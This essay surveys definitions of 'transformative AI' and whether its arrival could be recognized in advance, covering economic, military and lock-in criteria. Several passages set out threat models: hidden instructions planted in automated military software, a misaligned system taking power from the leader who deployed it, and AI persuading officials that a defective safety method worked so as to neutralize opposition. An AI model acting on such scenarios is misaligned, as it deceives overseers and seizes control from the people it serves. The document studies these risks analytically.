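Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that less transformative AI will very probably precede radically transformative AI. Their evidence is that the domestication of plants preceded the agricultural revolution and steam power preceded the industrial revolution. They call the alternative a radical shift, in which, for example, researchers in a secret program have a single innovative idea and deploy the result before society has any warning.

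Two cases are weak evidence, and the argument is partly circular. Any technology that becomes widespread has to start somewhere, so its effects will usually be narrow at first. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines before they drove textile mills and trains. The levels may therefore describe stages in the development of one technology, and the history doesn't show how long each stage would last for AI. At the announcement of *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a July statement by economists and AI researchers, the economist Anton Korinek contrasted the decades societies had to adapt to steam, electricity and computers with the few years they might have to adapt to AI.

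AI might also pass through the middle level without anyone noticing it in economic statistics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes the "productivity J-curve" described by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Statisticians initially miss much of what firms spend on reorganizing around a general-purpose technology, so measured gains appear only later. If AI reached the top level during that delay, the levels would still come in the order Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect, but the middle level would give little warning of the top one.

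The lower levels matter even if they are brief. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The organizers concluded that AI could badly destabilize the world before anyone develops radically transformative AI. Governments in the game tended to react slowly, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the organizers designed the rules and drew the lessons from their own experience of running the game. But it shows how a change on the middle level could cause a catastrophe without AI ever reaching the top.

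### Three present applications

AI that predicts how proteins fold is a good candidate for the narrow level. A biologist who can get a reliable prediction in minutes has little reason to go back to months of laboratory measurement, except to check difficult cases. That change is practically irreversible, but it affects one part of one science. If it led to many new medicines, the change would be broader and might move up a level.

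Military image analysis is harder to classify. Project Maven, a US military program, develops algorithms to analyze drone video. Horowitz distinguishes new military technology from military innovation, which is a significant change in how armed forces organize and fight. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first expected its planes to spot for battleships. Naval warfare changed only when the Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields. Software that does an analyst's old job faster is like those early spotter planes, and it reaches the narrow level only if commanders reorganize around it. In 2018, Horowitz judged that no use of AI had yet produced such an innovation.

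General-purpose language models have the potential to reach at least the middle level. People use them in many industries, companies build other products on them, and they are still improving quickly. Anyone can download some capable models, so no government could now withdraw them all. It is less certain whether their effects have reached the middle level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes AI's transformative economic impacts as still to come, and *The Agentic Economy* treats investment, business use and the electricity demand of data centers as preconditions for a deeper change, without inferring productivity gains from them. The models can reasonably be placed at the middle level by potential and somewhere on the way there by effect. But they also speed up AI research, so an evaluator could put them on the top level by potential alone.

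### How the word loosened

Horowitz's 2018 article places AI on a spectrum of ability from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays Go, to superintelligence, and uses "transformative AI" for everything in between that can go beyond a narrow task. An evaluator can apply this definition by testing a system, without waiting to see its impact. But an ordinary chatbot qualifies even if it changes nothing. The definition also excludes a superintelligence that remade civilization, along with the narrow systems whose effect on the balance of power is the article's main subject.

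In 2019, definitions again specified how large the effect must be, but in different ways. For a survey of experts, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. A percentage is easier to ask about than a historical comparison, but this definition excludes AI that transforms science or warfare while most people keep their jobs. Gruetzemacher et al. acknowledged that the definition was still very ambiguous for forecasting, so they asked about several scenarios.

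In a study of American attitudes to AI from the same year, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used the term for advanced AI whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Dafoe had earlier written of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. The study's wording keeps Karnofsky's scale, is easy to explain to the public, and lets people discuss a system before its effects arrive. But "may" makes the claim very hard to refute, and "long-term" sets no deadline for the impact.

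In 2024, Convergence Analysis defined transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This is close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, but it requires actual rather than potential change. Convergence Analysis also names the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, which belong to the top level. Electricity meets the definition but falls short of the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether AI of that importance would count. The examples Convergence Analysis gives are all extreme, including a virus that kills nearly everyone and a permanent dictatorship. An advantage of the definition is that it covers disasters as well as economic growth. But Convergence Analysis also discusses a delay between developing transformative AI and transforming society, which makes sense only if AI can be transformative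 before it causes the changes its definition requires.

Economists have used the term in at least three ways since 2025, sometimes within the same group. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, defined it by effect. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold is growth in total factor productivity at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. If it normally grows by about 1% a year, the threshold is 3–5%, and two centuries of ordinary gains would take roughly 40 to 70 years. This threshold is lower than Cotra's tenfold acceleration, but higher than any growth rate that electricity or computers sustained. Like every productivity measure, it doesn't cover political and military change.

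The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, defined transformative AI by ability for a September 2025 conference, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) turned into a book. According to their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It means millions of AI systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster. In their chapter on companies, *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) similarly define transformative AI as AI that spreads easily and surpasses human intellect in most domains.

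Defining transformative AI by its ability to transform the economy is useful to economists because it leaves open whether the AI would actually do so. Some of the contributors expected obstacles. Ben Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones), for example, argues in his chapter that bottlenecks would limit innovation even if AI supplied unlimited intelligence.

*The Economics of p(doom)* sets a much higher threshold for ability. Machines must be able to do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. This definition suits a model of what happens when human labor is no longer necessary, but it would exclude AI that caused a second industrial revolution if people were still better at even one valuable task.

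A third approach combines effect and ability. The definition in a December 2025 essay collection, whose editors again included Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, requires an economic transformation comparable to the industrial revolution "but on a much shorter timescale", as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. It also says that the systems surpass the most capable humans in multiple fields. If both are read as conditions, this is the strictest version, because it excludes slow transformations and those caused by less capable AI.

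Switching between these senses can change what a forecast means. In his article *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which shares its title with the NBER volume, Korinek writes that Amodei expects transformative AI by 2027, if not sooner. Amodei's own term is "powerful AI", which describes what the systems can do. The substitution is harmless as Korinek uses the term, but a reader who knows it from Open Philanthropy would read a prediction about what a few companies' software will be able to do as a prediction of an industrial revolution within two or three years.

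## Military power, political control and lock-in as forms of impact

Definitions based on growth or productivity leave out AI that changes who holds power without making anyone richer. Karnofsky's detailed 2016 definition includes such AI, because one of its descriptions covers surveillance and autonomous weapons that drive a large enough transition. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in power is enough to meet this definition, even if the economy grows as before.

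Dafoe also required a smaller change than Karnofsky did. In a footnote, he called changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts" and kept "transformative" for an intermediate size, well above the ordinary reorganization of industries. AI that could locate a rival's hidden nuclear missiles might count as transformative because it would remove the rival's ability to retaliate, though most people's daily lives would stay the same. Dafoe wanted a concept wide enough to connect with the general debate about AI. He also wanted researchers to watch for impacts that start small, because most people would have seen nothing revolutionary in the first steam engines. He conceded that a wider concept might distract researchers from the most important impacts.

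### Why a change in power might count

The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed who held power as well as what people produced, so a comparison based only on output leaves out part of what made them important. Farming probably brought more people under intense hierarchy. Industry may have had the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* credits the Industrial Revolution with creating the conditions for democracies to flourish, because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technologies and remain competitive. The link is loose, since the Soviet Union industrialized without becoming a democracy, but Muehlhauser also thought democracy important enough to make it one of his six measures.

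Political effects might also last longer than economic ones. Suppose AI doubles everyone's well-being 30 years earlier than it would have doubled otherwise. A regime that lowered everyone's well-being by a tenth of its level before the doubling would cancel that gain after 300 years, if the population stayed constant and every year mattered equally. If the regime were permanent, the harm would keep growing.

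*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a common objection that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods, often with an exception for extinction. In Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher Will MacAskill replies that other effects could be extremely persistent too, including institutions enforced by AI and a global concentration of power. He thinks such mechanisms are fairly likely to emerge within the lifetimes of people alive today, though he is not very confident.

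The industrial revolution began only about 250 years ago, so a worldwide regime that lasted a few centuries could have a comparable impact. The definition of transformative AI therefore doesn't depend on who is right about the very distant future.

### The lack of a common unit

The main argument against counting political effects is that nobody knows how to measure them against economic ones. An economist can compare growth of 3% with growth of 30%, but can't convert the end of elections into percentage points of growth. Without a common measure, almost any major political event could count as "comparable". The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution counted events such as the fall of the Soviet Union and the founding of the United Nations. If a definition included changes of that size, AI that swung one important election might qualify.

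It is also hard to say how much of a political change AI caused. Dafoe thought AI could give authoritarian governments new tools of repression but also make democratic governments more accountable. If the same software can have opposite effects in two countries, much of the difference must come from their institutions. The problem extends beyond politics, since factories also had different effects in different countries.

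*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) comes close to providing a common unit of impact. It measures a development by how much decisions about it change the expected value of the future, on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome. A development is a "grand challenge" if decisions about it move the expected value by at least 0.1% of the length of that scale.

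One example is a technology that might enable a totalitarian regime to seize 1% of all resources permanently. If the future would otherwise be as good as possible, value is proportional to resources, and the regime produces nothing of value, the loss is 1%. Even a one-in-ten chance of that loss would just reach the threshold. A worldwide totalitarian regime could cause a far greater loss, and it would count even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. The unit also works for people who care only about the next few decades, since they can measure the value of that period alone.

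This puts wealth, freedom and survival on one scale in principle, but anyone using the scale has to decide first what makes a future valuable. Two people who disagree about whether a comfortable dictatorship is better than a poor democracy will get different results. The 0.1% threshold also doesn't help with Karnofsky's comparison, because nobody has worked out where the industrial revolution would fall on the scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse designed the threshold to identify problems that deserve preparation, which is a much easier test to meet than matching the industrial revolution.

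A rougher test is how many people a political change affects, how deeply, and for how long. The agricultural and industrial revolutions eventually altered how most people lived, and nobody has reversed them. The fall of the Soviet Union directly changed the government of less than a tenth of humanity. The United Nations includes nearly every country, but its members kept control of their own laws and armies. This test excludes most geopolitical events but still allows some political changes to count, and the hardest cases still require judgment.

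### How AI could concentrate power

A dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and either group can abandon the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could end this dependence. If drones, robots and software performed the key functions of the state and obeyed the dictator's commands, no general could organize a mutiny and no police officer could refuse to fire on a crowd. This could happen without faster economic growth.

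Automated armies could also make coups easier. An insider might plant hidden instructions in the software, or a company that builds the systems might keep control of them. Elected leaders could use automated armies to stay in office illegally. A foreign government might use a cyberattack to take command of its enemy's forces instead of merely destroying them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed the general argument in a 2025 paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

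Automating the military might not make a ruler secure. A leader who replaces a million soldiers with one AI system no longer has to fear a mutiny, but depends completely on that system and on whoever can alter it. If the system's goals differ from the leader's, a leader who uses it to stage a coup may end up putting the AI in power. This would still be a radical change in power, but not the stable dictatorship the leader wanted.

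Fast growth could also concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two economies on the same growth path, one of them a period ahead. If the leader's economy starts out 2.7 times as large and both grow at the same constant rate, the ratio stays at 2.7. If growth accelerates so that each economy's size follows *e*^(*t*²), where *t* is the number of periods, the leader is 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times as large after two. A small lead in time becomes overwhelming, even though the follower never stops growing. The growth definition might cover this route to domination, but it would not cover an automated army in an economy growing at its usual pace.

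### How AI could make a regime last

Many emperors and dictators would have liked their rule to continue forever. Karnofsky asked why none of them succeeded, and how advanced technology might change that. He used "lock-in" for a state in which such features as who holds power or which ideology dominates stay fixed indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". His argument mostly concerns digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, though he thinks misaligned AI could have similar effects. He considered five sources of change that technology might remove:

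- Rulers age and die, and a lot changes when they hand over power. Digital people need not age or die.
- New generations replace old ones and bring different values. A population that does not die may have little room for newcomers.
- Governments cannot monitor everything their people do. Whoever controls the computers on which digital people live could see and control everything about them.
- Droughts, shortages and other natural events disrupt societies. Better technology could make such disruption extremely rare.
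- Most modern governments try to improve people's lives. Once little remains to improve, they may prefer to keep things as they are.

AI could also preserve a regime's values. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text exactly, but each generation reinterprets it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, which would preserve its officials as well as its laws.

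Digital error correction could protect those copies from gradual damage. A computer stores the same information in several places, compares the versions and restores any that differ. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage in a given year, and the computer repairs them annually by majority vote. The chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400, and more copies would lower it further. Karnofsky cites notes by the physicist Jess Riedel arguing that this method could achieve extreme stability. Riedel also wrote *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* with Finnveden and Shulman, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend as the best extended discussion of the subject.

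Error correction works less well against deliberate attack, since an intruder who alters every copy at once leaves no correct version to restore. It also preserves instructions that may not suit new circumstances, so a perfectly preserved regime could still make a disastrous mistake.

Karnofsky thought competition between societies was the source of change most likely to survive, because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. But competition might end too. A power that was a few months ahead in developing AI that automates science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology, enough to dominate the rest. Rival powers might instead agree to divide territory, perhaps with automated enforcement, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

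In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that permanent lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over everywhere. He thinks only a sudden, enormous leap by one AI system seems remotely capable of producing this, and he has long doubted that such a leap will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

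The point about aliens doesn't affect whether AI is transformative, since a regime's impact could match that of the industrial revolution long before aliens mattered. Hanson's first point is more serious, because even a regime that has to last only 300 years must survive its rivals.

Lock-in might become more likely over time because societies have many chances to enter it and cannot leave once they do. If a free society had a 1% chance each century of locking itself in, it would more likely than not be locked in after 69 centuries. This calculation assumes that the risk never falls and that nobody escapes. A society that understood the danger might well try to reduce it.

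Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century, and wrote that he was "far from confident" in his reasoning about it. He thought most of the case would hold without lock-in, since a change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different would matter even if nothing afterward stayed fixed. Lock-in also need not be bad, for example if it made protections for human rights permanent.

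### Whether the point of no return comes before growth

If AI can change who holds power without changing growth, economic statistics could give the wrong date for its most important effects. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that they probably will. He was mainly interested in the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which may come well before any visible catastrophe.

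Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Suppose the abilities needed to speed up growth arrive first and take five years to spread through the economy. The abilities needed to take power arrive two years later but take only one year to take effect. The point of no return then comes two years before growth accelerates, even though the abilities that caused it arrived later.

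Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the delays might differ in this way. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, while a conquest can be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. AI must also be cheaper than people to replace them in most jobs, but a system that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the secret adviser of a political faction. It might be enough for AI to persuade officials that a defective safety method had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, even if AI never governed.

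His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. Other societies had therefore lost much of their ability to prevent European domination before the industrial revolution appeared in the growth figures.

The example is weaker than it looks, because growth had already sped up in some places. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Anyone with good figures for the leading countries might have noticed before 1700 that something unusual was happening. This is a good reason to watch the leading economies instead of the world total, but growth is still not a reliable warning, because a ruler in Mexico in 1519 would have learned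 little from British population figures.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, still expects growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy them and raise growth in the months or years before substantially better AI arrives. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett made an opposing point, that economists have found new general-purpose technologies can reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganize around them.

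The slow adoption of earlier technologies supports only the economic half of Kokotajlo's comparison. Nobody has comparable evidence about how long AI would take to seize power, or whether it could. Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2020 that his arguments were not conclusive. They show that ordinary economic growth doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't establish whether AI would seize power or accelerate growth first.

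Cotra's growth definition already assumes profitable use, so a delay in adoption doesn't affect whether an AI meets it, but high cost does. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is unusually good at science and at predicting human behavior. Few employers could use it profitably, so it might not speed up growth tenfold, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opposition.

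The conceptual definition could include that system. By Muehlhauser's standard, the system could qualify at the point of no return if a large enough transition were certain to follow.

### Three political test cases

A worldwide surveillance state could exist while economic growth stayed at 3% a year. A war that AI decides within weeks, or human extinction caused by AI, would not have to involve faster growth either.

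| Outcome | Conceptual definition | AI-centric description | Growth definition | Dafoe's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide surveillance state | Yes, if AI brought it about | Yes, if surveillance was the main driver | No, unless the software could also speed up growth | Yes |
| Brief war decided by AI | Only if the result reorders the world | Only if AI was the main driver of the new order | No, unless the software could also speed up growth | Yes, if it radically changes the balance of power |
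| Human extinction | Yes, if AI was the main cause | Yes, if AI-centric technology was the main driver | Depends on what the software could have done for growth | Yes |

The surveillance state fits the conceptual definition well, because ending political freedom everywhere for centuries would change the nature of civilization even if people continued to get richer at the usual rate. It would fit the AI-centric description only if the surveillance also mattered more than the party, police and army that used it.

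A surveillance state in one country would qualify less easily, partly because it might not last. If its economy grew by 3% a year and a rival's grew by 30%, the ratio of the rival's economy to its own would increase about tenfold in a decade. A regime with ordinary growth could therefore probably last permanently only if it covered the whole world or if all its rivals grew as slowly.

It is less clear whether AI counts as transformative if the regime is older than the AI. Suppose a worldwide dictatorship already exists, and AI surveillance prevents the revolution that would have ended it. Daily life goes on as before, so AI has not precipitated a transition in any ordinary sense, though it may have determined the course of the next thousand years. Dafoe's word "changes" fits this case equally badly. Cotra's shorter wording from 2020 works better because it refers to AI's impact on "the world's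 trajectory", which preventing a revolution changes. People worried about lock-in have reason to prefer that wording, although applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI.

Whether AI that wins a war counts as transformative depends on the peace that follows. World War II decided who ruled half of Europe for more than 40 years, yet it had no lasting effect on Muehlhauser's six curves. If AI wins a war in three weeks and the victor annexes a province, the AI was decisive but not transformative under any of these definitions. If the victor disarms every other country and governs the world for centuries, the conceptual definition would include the AI as long as it was the main cause. The AI-centric description might still exclude it, because a historian could reasonably argue that the victor's later decisions did more to create the new order than the weapons did.

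AI used in a war could meet Dafoe's definition but not Karnofsky's. If the war showed that AI could disable any country's nuclear weapons, governments everywhere would have to rethink their defenses and alliances. That is a radical change in power, so it meets Dafoe's definition. Karnofsky's definition requires an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, so the AI would not meet it unless the war led to much larger changes in how people lived.

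Extinction is the clearest case of the three. The definition includes anything "more significant than" the two revolutions, so it would be too narrow to exclude extinction on the grounds that a transition must lead to another state of civilization. Karnofsky supports the broader reading by listing pandemics among other potentially transformative developments. Dafoe included extinction among the risks of advanced AI.

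The detailed definition would not count an AI that independently designed a virus that killed everyone. The virus would not be AI-centric technology, so the case would have to fit the research description, which requires people to credit the technology with the transition, and nobody would be left to do so. The growth definition gives an even stranger result, because it depends on whether the AI could have made the economy grow ten times faster and not on the deaths. Software that could only design the virus would fail, while a more versatile system that caused the same deaths would pass if its profitable uses could have sped up growth that much.

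## Whether the transition could be recognized before it is complete

Someone who watches only economic growth could miss a change in who holds power. They might also learn of an economic transition decades late, because three things can happen at very different times: people build the technology, its eventual impact becomes effectively assured, and its effects become visible.

### Existence, assurance and visible effects

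James Watt's improved steam engine entered commercial use in 1776. In the 2019 note that clarified Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, Muehlhauser suggested that the industrial revolution's impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. Average world income did not rise steeply until after about 1850. If these dates are right, the impact was all but guaranteed more than 30 years after the engine entered use, but it took another 40 years to become obvious worldwide.

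The date by which the transition was assured is the hardest to establish, even in hindsight. Muehlhauser offered 1810 as an analogy and did not argue for it. To defend that date, a historian would have to show that nothing likely to happen after 1810 could have stopped industrialization. Engineers in several countries were building steam engines by then, so a French conquest of Britain would probably have delayed industrialization without ending it. But this doesn't show that growth was bound to continue for two more centuries.

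The impact could seem assured before the technology exists. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky called AI that automates science "in a sense 'inevitable'" if society and computing keep advancing, because human brains are numerous and don't seem to need rare materials. If that were enough, the impact would have been assured long before anyone trained a neural network, and the date it became assured would be useless for planning. Muehlhauser avoided this problem by counting the impact as assured only once developments in AI lock it in. A practical version of his standard is that the impact is assured once governments and companies can no longer realistically prevent it. People who want to influence the outcome have to act before then, whether or not the effects are visible.

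### What people saw during the industrial revolution

The leading economists of the period expected growth to end. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country would eventually acquire all the riches its soil and situation allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would grow until it had used up any gain in food. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would force farmers onto worse land, which would raise food prices and lower profits until nobody had a reason to invest.

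E. A. Wrigley argues that this reasoning was sound for every economy the three economists knew, because the amount of land limited growth in all of them. They did not realize that coal was already removing this limit in their own country. British coal output at least doubled in the second half of the 18th century, but that growth would have meant little to anyone who did not already suspect that energy limited the economy.

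Other people noticed large changes without expecting two centuries of growth. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. In 1815 the cotton manufacturer Robert Owen argued that the spread of manufacturing was giving the whole population a new character. He recognized something close to a change in the nature of civilization about five years after Muehlhauser's date, by observing mills and their workers.

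The industrial revolution was named decades after it began, and its growth was measured even later. French writers used the phrase by the 1830s and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845, but it became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884. Simon Kuznets prepared the first official estimates of American national income in 1934, and historians reconstructed Britain's growth during the industrial revolution decades after that.

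Good statistics might not have helped people recognize the industrial revolution much earlier. On the lower modern estimates, British growth rose by little more than one percentage point over two generations. Suppose that harvests and wars typically moved growth up or down by three points a year. The average over *n* years has a typical error of 3/√*n* points, so a one-point rise takes 36 years to reach twice the error. A jump in annual growth from 3% to 30% would be obvious within a year. The transitions that are hard to recognize in time are therefore mostly slow ones, or fast ones that become irreversible before they affect growth.

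The example of Smith, Malthus and Ricardo shows that capable observers can live through the start of a transition and reasonably expect the opposite. It does not show that economists who expect little from AI are also wrong, since many technologies have disappointed people who expected a revolution.

### Projecting an underlying trend

Karnofsky accepted that no index of "transformativeness" goes up every year. He also doubted that transformative AI would feel as though it was on the way long before it arrived. He proposed instead to project something that does rise steadily and is linked to the outcome. For example, in January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and fewer deaths, and nothing about daily life in most countries suggested that schools would close and hospitals would overflow. But cases were growing exponentially, and some people correctly extrapolated to a global emergency.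 Climate scientists similarly forecast warming from greenhouse gas emissions, and would predict much less if they only extended past temperatures.

The comparison is right about how exponential growth looks while it is happening. If AI's share of the world's work doubled every year until AI did all of it, the share would be only about 3% five years earlier. An economist measuring it then could reasonably describe AI as a minor technology.

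The comparison is weaker here because the threshold for AI is much less certain. Karnofsky also used the example of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F and will boil at 212°F. Water's boiling point and a hospital's number of beds are known, but the medians of Cotra's anchors for AI range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. Even if effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, crossing that range would take almost 13 years. A forecaster who relies on this trend can say that transformative AI is plausible within a certain period, but not whether it is one year away or ten.

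Epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from, and by February 2020 they could see what COVID-19 had done to hospitals in Wuhan, but no society has gone through a transition caused by AI. People also changed the course of the epidemic by staying home, and governments could similarly change the course of AI by restricting it, so a projection can be a good warning even if what it predicts doesn't happen.

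Karnofsky thought it unreliable to project the trend in AI's abilities, because AI does not pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell a dog from a cat in a photograph. He compared the problem to watching a child grow up without knowing how people usually mature, since little about an eight-year-old shows how close the child is to making a scientific discovery. Like Cotra, he also found that researchers disagreed completely about how much progress a given result represented.

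Surveys of AI researchers did not solve the problem of recognizing the transition before it is complete. In a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Other respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was about 2138. The two events are nearly the same, so a difference of almost 80 years suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either.

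Forecasters now have a measure of AI ability that Karnofsky lacked in 2021. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported in July that this length had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. The trend is real, but it only measures progress in software, which is probably AI's strongest area. By July, the best models had also reached the top of the scale, because METR could not design standard tasks long enough to challenge them. The tasks are unusually well specified, and the people METR compared with the AI were new to the software, so an experienced employee might finish some of them in a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that AI always completes a third of the tasks at the 50% mark, sometimes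 completes another third and never completes the rest.

Financial trends can be even harder to interpret. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annual rate of 8,400%. If that continued, its revenue would equal the size of today's entire world economy in early 2028, which nobody should expect. Case counts in an epidemic can't exceed the population either, so a forecaster needs some idea of when growth will slow as well as how fast it is now.

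### Economic tests for an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic data for signs of a singularity, which he defines as the point after which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He derived several tests from a growth model and concluded that the singularity "is not near". According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he ran six tests and took "not near" to mean not before 2100.

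One of the tests is whether productivity growth is speeding up, as it should if machines are beginning to design better machines. Nordhaus found that it was slowing. Another is whether the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital is rising toward 100%, as it should if machines are replacing workers.

These tests are poor at detecting an acceleration that begins in a small industry, though they work well for one that builds up gradually through the whole economy. AI research inside a few companies could become many times faster with almost no effect on national productivity. Nordhaus's results are therefore evidence that the acceleration had not begun in the period his data cover, but they are weak evidence about whether it could start within a decade.

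Long-term interest rates are a more promising signal because they reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

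In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their consumption. Suppose impatience is 1% a year and consumption is expected to grow by 3% a year, so the rate is 4%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% after 20 years, the rate on a 30-year loan would be 13%. A 50% chance of that jump would raise the rate only to about 6%, and a 10% chance only to about 4.3%. The effect is small at low probabilities because lenders care most about the future in which they are poorer and need the money more.

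When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. The calculation above suggests only that investors were not confident it was coming. A 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades, which was enough to interest Open Philanthropy, could hardly be distinguished from no chance by looking at these rates.

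Other economists disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the AI workforce will go mainly to people who are already wealthy when it arrives. Under that assumption, everyone wants to hold more wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly brings new or much better goods, a dollar might buy more satisfaction later than it does now, so people might save more, and rates could fall as transformative AI approached.

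Interest rates also respond to many things besides expectations about AI. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reported that officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were worried about rising bond yields in October 2026 and about growing debt, some of it borrowed to build AI. Inflation was also high. Expectations about AI could raise yields under these conditions, but a rise would have too many other possible explanations to be a useful signal.

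### How long earlier technologies took to show up

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to supply half. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

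By this standard, it would be surprising if AI already had a large effect on productivity, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. But a technology that will never matter much would also show little effect this early. A better approach is to look for the change that comes before the productivity gains, which for electricity was the reorganization of factories.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published an economic outlook in December 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD found that less than 10% of individuals use AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms with AI have yet to reorganize their processes around it. Because use is low, the weak productivity figures are less informative about what AI can do. Any large economic effect still depends on changes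 that firms have not made.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. In October, the IMF forecast that growth would fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027. World growth has therefore slowed in a year of extremely fast progress in AI. The main reason is an energy shock; the IMF assumes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices. Both organizations think the AI boom has softened the shock's effect, though nobody can observe how fast the world would have grown without AI.

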